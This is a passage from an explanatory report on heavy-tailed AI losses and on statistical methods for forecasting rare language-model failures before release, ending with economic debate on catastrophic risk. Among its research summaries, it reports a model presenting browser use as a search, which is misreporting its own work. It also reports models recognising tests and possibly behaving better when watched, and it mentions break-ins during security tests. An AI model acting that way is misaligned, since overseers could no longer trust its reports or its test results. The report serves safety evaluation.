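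The authors acknowledge several biases and limitations. Press coverage rises with public interest in AI, but they suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported, which would make the fall look steeper than it was. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The disclosures mix actual harm with prevented harm, and several series have no data for 2023. Three yearly data points are too few to establish a statistical trend. Consumer products also dominate the usage figures, although the report is mainly about business agents.

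The same report argues that the worst single losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits. These examples are consistent with a thickening tail, but they are selected cases, and some of the amounts are still only claims.

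The largest loss also tends to grow when there are more incidents, even if the loss distribution stays the same. With a tail index of 1, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss 3.8 times larger. A claim for tens of millions exceeds an airline refund by far more than that, but nobody has checked whether the refund was the largest AI loss of its year.

The risk of disaster could rise even as the incident rate falls. Suppose incidents of $1 million or more become 80% rarer per unit of use, while their tail index drops from 1.5 to 1.1. Losses above $1 billion would then become about three times more common per unit of use. The incident rate doesn't measure the cost of incidents, so it cannot rule this out.

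### Cyber losses, banks, epidemics and wars

Few AI losses are on record, so researchers look to other fields. Three studies have fitted tails to cyber losses: *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022), *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021), and *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). The table compares their results with estimates from other fields. The mean is infinite when the tail index is 1 or below.

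| Losses | Data | Tail index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime in France | 60,985 losses from police complaints | 1.24 | Dacorogna and colleagues |
| Cyber incidents, mostly in the US | 3,792 losses from public reports | typically below 0.5 | Malavasi and colleagues |
| Cyber catastrophes | 24 events in 30 years, plus smaller insurance claims | about 0.7 to 0.85 | Henderson and colleagues |
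| Bank operational losses | eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Epidemics | 72 epidemics since 429 BC | about 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Wars | sizes and intensities of past wars | 1 or below | Chen and Wang |

All the estimates imply heavy tails, but the cyber studies disagree about whether the mean is finite. Much of the disagreement probably comes from who reported the losses. The French complaints came from individuals and mostly small businesses outside the big cities, who cannot lose billions. The American data came from news reports, regulators and similar public sources, and fewer than 3% of the 132,126 recorded events had a usable loss figure. Even the French result is uncertain, because a Hill estimate from the same data puts the index between roughly 0.7 and 1.8.

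Selective reporting can make a tail look heavier than it is. If a loss ten times larger is three times more likely to enter a database, a true index of 1.5 appears as about 1.0. The French index would appear as 0.5 if a loss ten times larger were about five and a half times more likely to enter, which is plausible for a database built partly from news reports. The distortion fades among the very largest losses if all of them become public.

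Researchers also dispute whether a power law is the right curve. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean. The median loss is $108,000 and the mean is $16.8 million, which is higher than 90% of all losses. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a log-normal curve and a power law with an upper limit fitted the sizes of hacking breaches equally well. It puts the natural maximum at tens of billions of stolen records. Breaches of more than a billion records had already happened, so the power law could not continue much further.

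A single event can dominate the data on bank losses too. *Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) describes an international bank whose largest external fraud loss, from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, was 37 times the second largest and 309 times the average. An analyst using the bank's data from a few years before the scheme collapsed would have estimated a much thinner tail.

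Some forecasts can still be useful when the index is below 1. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a cyber event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020–2024 should occur about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. They call this catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other insurance lines. They assume that the power law continues well beyond the recent data, and they use the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss.

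How well these comparisons fit depends on the harm. If a criminal hijacks an AI agent to steal data, the result is a cyber loss, so cyber data are clearly relevant. But Trout and colleagues point out that although employees can also fall for scams, nobody updates all employees' minds at the same moment. AI losses could therefore coincide more often than past cyber losses did. Epidemics are a reasonable comparison for an AI-assisted biological attack because the pathogen would spread from person to person, though a designed pathogen might differ from past ones. Epidemics are a poor comparison for a faulty AI purchasing agent. The size of a war depends on decisions to escalate, and AI could change how governments make those decisions.

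*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that, for now, models of shared AI failures can only be calibrated on analogues, because there is no loss history from which to estimate how strongly large AI losses coincide. It recommends using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases.

### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, turns this borrowing into a method. The analyst starts with a known distribution F_old for a similar process without AI, such as picking times in a conventional warehouse. With a small probability ε, the analyst replaces the ordinary outcome with a severe failure from a heavy-tailed distribution F_tail:

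$$F_{AI}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{old}(t) + \varepsilon\,F_{tail}(t)$$

Experts choose ε and the shape ξ of the severe tail, and revise both as data arrive.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on an invented logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. With AI, picking takes 8 units of time on average instead of 10, but has a 2% chance of an extreme delay. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cut the mean outcome from 12.97 to 11.83 and the 95% value at risk from 42.84 to 30.58, but raised the expected shortfall from 50.45 to 63.09. A manager who looked only at the mean and the value at risk would conclude that AI was safer.

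In a second simulation, each stage could move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and full use of AI made all three figures worse. Neither result is evidence about actual AI systems, because Perrier built the rare severe failures into the inputs.

The next table shows how much depends on the experts' two numbers. It assumes that an ordinary AI failure costs $10,000 on average and that the costs of severe failures follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $1 million.

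| Share of severe failures, ε | Shape, ξ (tail index) | Mean cost per failure | Chance that a failure costs over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 (2) | $12,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 0.1% | 0.8 (1.25) | $15,000 | 1 in 4.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1.2 (0.83) | infinite | 1 in 370,000 |
| 2% | 0.5 (2) | $50,000 | 1 in 13 million |
| 2% | 0.8 (1.25) | $110,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 2% | 1.2 (0.83) | infinite | 1 in 18,000 |

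The chance of a billion-dollar failure is almost 14,000 times higher in the last row than in the first, although at least 98% of failures are ordinary in both. Experience would correct a wrong ε fairly quickly. If the true share of severe failures were 2%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 150 failures. The shape takes much longer to learn, because at a share of 0.1% a company would need about 50,000 failures to collect 50 severe ones. Until then, the method's tail is mostly expert opinion, but the method is still useful for making assumptions explicit and comparing them.

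### The case for thinner tails

Doubts about heavy tails start with the modest size of recorded AI harms. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database as examples of individual and local harm. Their argument for catastrophic harm relies largely on scenarios and the capabilities of AI systems, and has no loss history to support it.

Self-driving cars have one of the longer records of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined those from 2014 to 2025 and rated 96% of them negligible or minor. Only three counted as "substantial". Severity-weighted incidents trended upward, but a trend that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time if nothing had changed. The harm from a single car crash is physically limited, so this record is weak evidence about a fault that affects a whole fleet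 or about agents that control money and software.

The absence of a huge AI loss also proves little over such a short period. If billion-dollar accidents happened on average once in 30 years, the chance of seeing none in the first three years would still be 90%. The risk is also changing as people give agents more permissions and more money to handle.

A better argument for thinner tails is that people respond to harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within a week, and developers patch known weaknesses quickly. Trout and colleagues add that frequent rebuilding of AI systems leaves less time for hidden faults to accumulate. In the model of spreading harm, a fast and reliable response raises the tail index or cuts off the tail. This argument is strong for outages and visible misbehaviour, but weaker for harms that occur before anyone notices. It fails for harms that nobody can reverse,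 such as the release of a pathogen.

The evidence makes heavy tails likely for AI losses that resemble cyber losses, but it does not show whether the mean of those losses is finite. For unprecedented catastrophes, the mechanisms justify concern but do not provide a tail index.

### Data that would separate the views

Insurance claims would help most, because they come from a known group of policyholders and include routine losses as well as widely reported ones. Analysts would need the cost of each incident, its cause, and the amount of AI use it arose from. They could then estimate the tail without relying on which incidents journalists choose to cover.

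Waiting for record losses would be a slow way to learn how heavy the tail is. New records beat old ones by wider margins when the tail is heavier, but a thousand incidents from an unchanging distribution contain only about seven records, counting the first incident.

Researchers could get answers sooner by studying small events. For harm that spreads, they could measure how fast each minor outbreak doubles and how long defenders take to stop it. For shared failures, they could count the customers affected by each fault and map which agents depend on the same models, clouds and tools. Security teams could separate attacks by motive and record failed attempts on shared infrastructure as well as successful thefts. To look for thresholds, researchers could add agents or permissions step by step in a sealed simulation and measure whether damage rises smoothly or jumps.

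## Estimating rare AI failures from limited tests

There have been too few large AI losses to show the shape of their tail, but developers can run a model thousands of times before release and count how often it fails. However, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test set typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore happen every day after release.

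### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out every failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it leaves open is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests cannot show that. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

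A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions, because the results are not independent. Test results also apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified traditional test sets as tests almost 100% of the time, but classified real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a test with no failures is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

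OpenAI therefore also replays recent real conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these as tests, about the same share as for real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from this method with the rates measured after release for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

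Replaying more conversations helps only up to a point. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. To study rarer failures, testers have to extrapolate from the results they have or find a way to make the failures more common.

### Extreme value theory

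Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent draws tend to follow a bell curve whatever the original distribution. Something similar is true of maxima. Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws. For most well-known distributions, there are constants a_n and b_n for which, as n grows,

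$$P\left(\frac{M_n - b_n}{a_n} \le x\right) \to \exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the generalised Pareto law, and there are again three types of curve, for positive, negative and zero values of ξ. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution.

The exponential distribution shows how the Gumbel case arises. A single draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x), so the chance that all n draws are below log n + t is (1 − e^(−t)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−t)). For large n, then, increasing the sample size only shifts the distribution of the maximum, and each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds about 2.3 to the typical maximum. With a Pareto distribution, each tenfold increase multiplies the typical maximum by a constant factor instead.

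So few shapes are possible because the largest of several maxima is also the largest of all the draws they came from. For example, the largest of a million draws is also the largest of a thousand values, each the largest of a thousand draws. Any curve that describes maxima for large samples must therefore keep its shape, apart from shifting and stretching, when one takes the largest of many values drawn from it, and only these three types of curve do.

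An analyst can use this result to estimate values beyond the data, but the estimates depend heavily on the shape parameter ξ. Suppose testers measure how long an AI agent keeps working after they tell it to stop. In 1% of tests it takes more than 10 seconds, and the scale of the excess is 5 seconds. The delay expected once in a million tests is then 56 seconds if ξ is zero, 143 seconds if ξ is 0.2, and 31 seconds if ξ is −0.2. With 10,000 tests, only 100 delays exceed 10 seconds, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with all three delays.

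Engelke and colleagues stress that data contain no information about regions without observations, so any guarantee about those regions needs extra assumptions. One is that the tail has already settled into its limiting shape at the chosen threshold. The analyst can check this roughly by trying several thresholds. Another is that future extremes will come from the same distribution as the tests, which is harder to check before release.

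### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues apply this theory to language models. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on another try. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer shows a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% and one with a probability of one in a billion can both produce a refusal on the first try, so counting failures would make them look equally safe.

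A straight line fitted to probabilities would eventually predict values above 1. To prevent this, the method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −0.8 for 10% and 2.25 for 90%, and it has no upper limit. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

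$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and a is negative. The researchers rank the test queries by score and fit the line to the ten highest. The third-highest score in a test of 1,000 queries, for example, counts as the score that about 3 queries in 1,000 reach. To forecast the riskiest of n queries in use, they set S to 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability:

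$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10^−6 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10^−4 for the riskiest of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then divides the exponent by 1.5, so it goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad answers.

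The researchers expect a Gumbel shape by analogy with model training. A model's error falls along a predictable curve as developers train it with more computing power, and the researchers reason that searching through more queries is a similar kind of optimisation. This analogy is not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, another model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers measured how likely each query was to elicit harmful output from four 2024 Claude models. They usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling and checking many answers.

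Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all settings, which included tests with as few as 100 queries. The table compares the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries and calculates the extremes from that curve. Average errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

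| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries in use | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because most of its data come from ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50, so it gives only a rough estimate of the highest elicitation probability.

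Forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17, although the probabilities were higher to begin with, which left less room for error. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

Risks that look small for a single query add up over many queries. If a model receives 100,000 queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

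The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but a model that answers billions of queries would need a much larger extrapolation. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

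The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and small probabilities take a lot of computation to measure. Direct sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single sample can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. The table compares one answer per request, in which the model always chose the most likely next word, with 10,000 random samples per request.

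| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. A request counts if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the higher share does not mean that the model usually complies. The figures also depend on the judge, a small language model that decides which answers are harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the right-hand column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least for its answers.

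Angell and colleagues avoid most of this sampling with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to produce a copy that refuses less often, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

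$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the copy, so the copy gives one once in ten tries. In 500 samples, the copy gives about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

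The copy must not differ too much from the original. A heavily altered copy produces many harmful answers, but the original would almost never produce many of them. A few answers then get most of the weight, which makes the estimate noisy. Angell and colleagues use a small part of the benchmark to choose how much to alter the copy. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Both methods used the same judge, so the match does not show that the judge was right.

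Because each estimate took less compute, they could also test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A test that includes only one version of each request can miss most of the risk.

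The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers of closed models usually don't have. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, so the method still needs testing on agents that take many steps.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers and works toward a rare event in stages. For example, a tester might look for prompts that produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The tester keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest answers, creates variations that produce answers at least as long, and again keeps the top tenth. After three rounds, the tester has found the answer length that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations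 to estimate a probability, and they tested the method on two closed models and ten open ones.

The prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text, and using a different procedure changed the estimates a great deal. The results are intended for comparing models under identical conditions, not for estimating how often real users would see the behaviour.

### When the tests lack a rare kind of input

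A forecast can be badly wrong even if the test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a type of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million queries and is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test scores would describe only the common prompts, so the forecast would be too low.

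They split the forecast error into three parts. The first is random noise, because the line depends on only a few scores. With ten scores, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. The second is curvature, when the true tail bends away from the line in either direction. The third occurs when the tests miss a rare and risky kind of input, which always lowers the forecast. A better curve would not necessarily help, because a model's scores on common inputs may contain no information about its scores on rare ones.

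Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts.

The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Gemma 3 had its smallest shortfall at one billion parameters and its largest at 27 billion.

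These figures come from difficult conditions, since the test used only 44 prompts and the factors are from the least favourable deployment sizes. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecasts were too high for four of five WildChat scores, including one very similar to the offensive-word score. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecasts by adding the same safety margin every time.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

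Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group that stands in for testing and a large group that stands in for use. They use the small group to forecast the highest risk scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming predictably unsafe. In a run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment aimed at raising a risk score.

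The researchers tested it on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Attacks written specifically to break the model made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on average. A typical forecast was off by a factor of more than 50 before the training and about two afterwards. Ordinary training to make the model keep the password secret cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

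In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training did about as well. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

The score depends only on the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model's measured risk could fall without the model becoming safer, for example if it began revealing the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The untrained model revealed the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none.

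In the first attempts on toxic prompts, the trained models lost the ability to answer ordinary questions and mostly produced asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence for the method. The gentler version avoided this problem in nearly every reply they checked.

All the trained language models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. More importantly, the training data included the rare kinds of input that later appeared in the evaluation. The method can help when a small test set happens to lack a known kind of attack, but the experiments provide no evidence that it would work for an attack nobody has imagined.

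### From failure probability to harm

All of these estimates concern a failure that somebody has defined in advance. If a system has N uses a year, fails with probability p, and causes a harm Z each time it fails, the expected harm is

$$E[\text{harm}] = N\,p\,E[Z]$$

Tests can help estimate p, which a regulator could compare with an acceptable limit. The tests provide no information about Z unless the testers also measure what each failure does to people or property.

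Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a year and fail once in a million tasks, or about ten times a year. Each failure costs at least $10,000, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution. If the tail index is 1.5, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, and a loss above $1 billion occurs about once in three million years. If the index is 0.8, the expected loss is infinite, and a loss above $1 billion occurs about once in 1,000 years. The test results would be identical in both cases. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth would make billion-dollar losses ten times rarer, but the company still would not know which tail index applied.

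Jones and colleagues extrapolate the tail of a distribution of elicitation probabilities, which can never exceed 1. That tail cannot show how large the losses could be, because the same set of elicitation probabilities is compatible with small losses or enormous ones.

The harm from a failure can sometimes be estimated simply from the model's answer. Eshra and colleagues measure severity partly by the length of an answer, and a longer answer uses more computing power. For dangerous information, the harm depends mostly on what happens after the answer. A curious student and a terrorist with a laboratory could receive the same text, with the same elicitation probability. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how many would-be attackers use the model, whether they could have found the information elsewhere, and how likely they are to succeed.

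Failures that nobody has defined in advance, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, are even harder to estimate. Replaying conversations can reveal some of them. OpenAI used an automated auditor to search replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Before the release of GPT-5.1, it would have caught the model using a web browser as a calculator but presenting this as a search. However, the auditor has to recognise the behaviour as a problem, and the behaviour has to be fairly common. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000.

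## Deciding when the expected loss has no stable value

Somebody has to decide whether to release a model even when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm. The usual method is to compare the expected loss with the expected benefits, but it fails when the expected loss depends mostly on outcomes that nobody has observed. Economists have argued since 2009 about what to do in that case, mostly with climate change in mind, but much of the argument carries over to AI.

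### The dismal theorem

The debate started with the dismal theorem, which Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem uses a simple two-period model in which people consume one unit of goods today and an uncertain amount C in the future, after subtracting all damage. It concerns the price M, in today's consumption, that they would pay for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. M rises as they become more afraid of a very poor future.

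An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. In the standard utility function it is worth C^(-η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. With a factor β for how much people care about the future, the price is

$$M = \beta\,E\left[C^{-\eta}\right]$$

Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If people know s, the price is finite:

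$$M(s) = \beta\,\exp\left(-\eta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\right)$$

With η at 2, β at 1 and μ at 0, the price is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, and 66 million when s is 3.

The theorem's first premise is that people do not know s and have to infer it from n observations. They start with a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any data, in which the probability of a large s falls as s^(-k). After the data arrive, it falls as s^(-(n+k)). More data make the power steeper, but it is still a power. The price is now an average over everything s could be:

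$$M = \int_0^\infty M(s)\,p(s \mid \text{data})\,ds = \infty$$

The integral is infinite because M(s) grows faster than any power of s can shrink. The formula also depends on the assumptions that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero, and that people choose by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities.

The infinity comes from futures in which nobody could live. If n + k is 20, η is 2 and the past observations varied little, the contributions to the average shrink as C falls to roughly 1/20,000 of today's level, then grow again as C falls further.

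Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, below which civilisation ends, and ties it to a number λ that measures how much people would pay to avoid that end. With λ at 100, they would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 0.01% chance of it. If η is 2, the share of consumption they would pay to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the share is 33% when λ is 100 and 83% when λ is 1,000. Studies of individual behaviour suggest a λ of about 100 for one person's own life, but nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation. In the theorem's final form, the price M rises without limit as λ does, however much data people have.

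### How much people know about the scale

The result depends heavily on the choice of prior. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sees no good reason to describe future consumption with a single unknown scale, and notes that another standard way of representing ignorance gives an exponential prior instead of a power law. An exponential prior has a thinner tail, but the price in the example above would still be infinite, because the average of exp(η²s²/2) over an exponential distribution is infinite. For the price to be finite, the prior density would have to fall about as fast as a bell curve at large values of s, or s would need a firm upper limit.

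Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that scientists can set upper limits because they learn from physics as well as from samples. Using 400,000 years of ice-core records, he estimates that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage to human welfare, which is what matters for the theorem. Nordhaus's objection is weaker still for AI, where even a physical limit like the one on temperature is unavailable.

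Nordhaus also argues that a heavy tail alone does not make the price infinite. If 1/C, rather than the logarithm of C, follows a power law with tail index a, the price is finite whenever a is larger than η. To estimate a, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The index was 4.2 for all the falls and 2.4 for those of more than 70%, with a standard error of 0.75.

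Nordhaus concluded that with an index of 3, the price would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But he confused the tail index with the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower for this tail. His condition applies to the density exponent, so the correct threshold is 3. For the worst disasters the threshold is 2.4, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. The data therefore offer less reassurance than Nordhaus thought. They also come from single countries, which could usually still trade with the rest of the world.

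### The value of consumption near zero

Most critics find the utility function harder to accept than the tail. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^20, but no government behaves this way and few people would want one to.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. The expected value of that unit is then finite however heavy the tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the cap is 100 times today's value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of total ruin then raises the expected value by about 10%. A one-in-ten chance that consumption halves raises it by 30% if η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, even though this risk has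 no extreme tail. For AI, this means that a fairly likely harm that is severe but falls short of extinction may be enough to make a strong case for precaution.

Millner prefers a smooth function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth (ν + C/η)^(-η), up to a constant. The parameter ν keeps this value finite at zero consumption. In Millner's example, with η at 4 and a very heavy tail, the price changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, and hardly changes above 1. The price is therefore stable only at values of ν that imply destitution is a fairly mild misfortune. With ν at 1, an extra unit is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone who has nothing as to someone with today's average consumption, compared with about four billion times as much with ν at 0.001. Conte and Kelly note that some empirical estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative.

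In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman accepts that real willingness to pay is finite. He calls the infinity a "side show" and says the real trouble is how much the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check. In his deliberately crude example, the usual American value of a life, about $10 million, is 200 years of average income, so each person would pay about ten years' income to remove a 5% chance of warming that ended humanity. That figure would be lower because the event is far off and higher because everyone would die at once, but nobody knows by how much.

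Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, points out that even how to value a civilisation is disputed, since it may be worth more than the sum of the lives in it. Frank also cites calculations by the economist Simon Dietz that allowed for losses of up to 99% of consumption. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was between $224 and $378, depending on the discounting, compared with about $43 in the US government's estimate from the same model. The government used higher discount rates, so not all of the difference comes from the tail. Dietz's results also show that discounting still matters when the tail is heavy, although Weitzman had suggested it might not.

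Weitzman's formula also omits population. On Millner's reading, it measures average welfare, so a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves the survivors as well off as before counts as no loss. Millner instead multiplies the number of people by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed critical level. Extinction then scores zero, so the loss is finite. The size of that loss depends on the critical level and on whether future generations count, which makes choosing the bound an openly ethical decision.

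### From an infinite price to a budget

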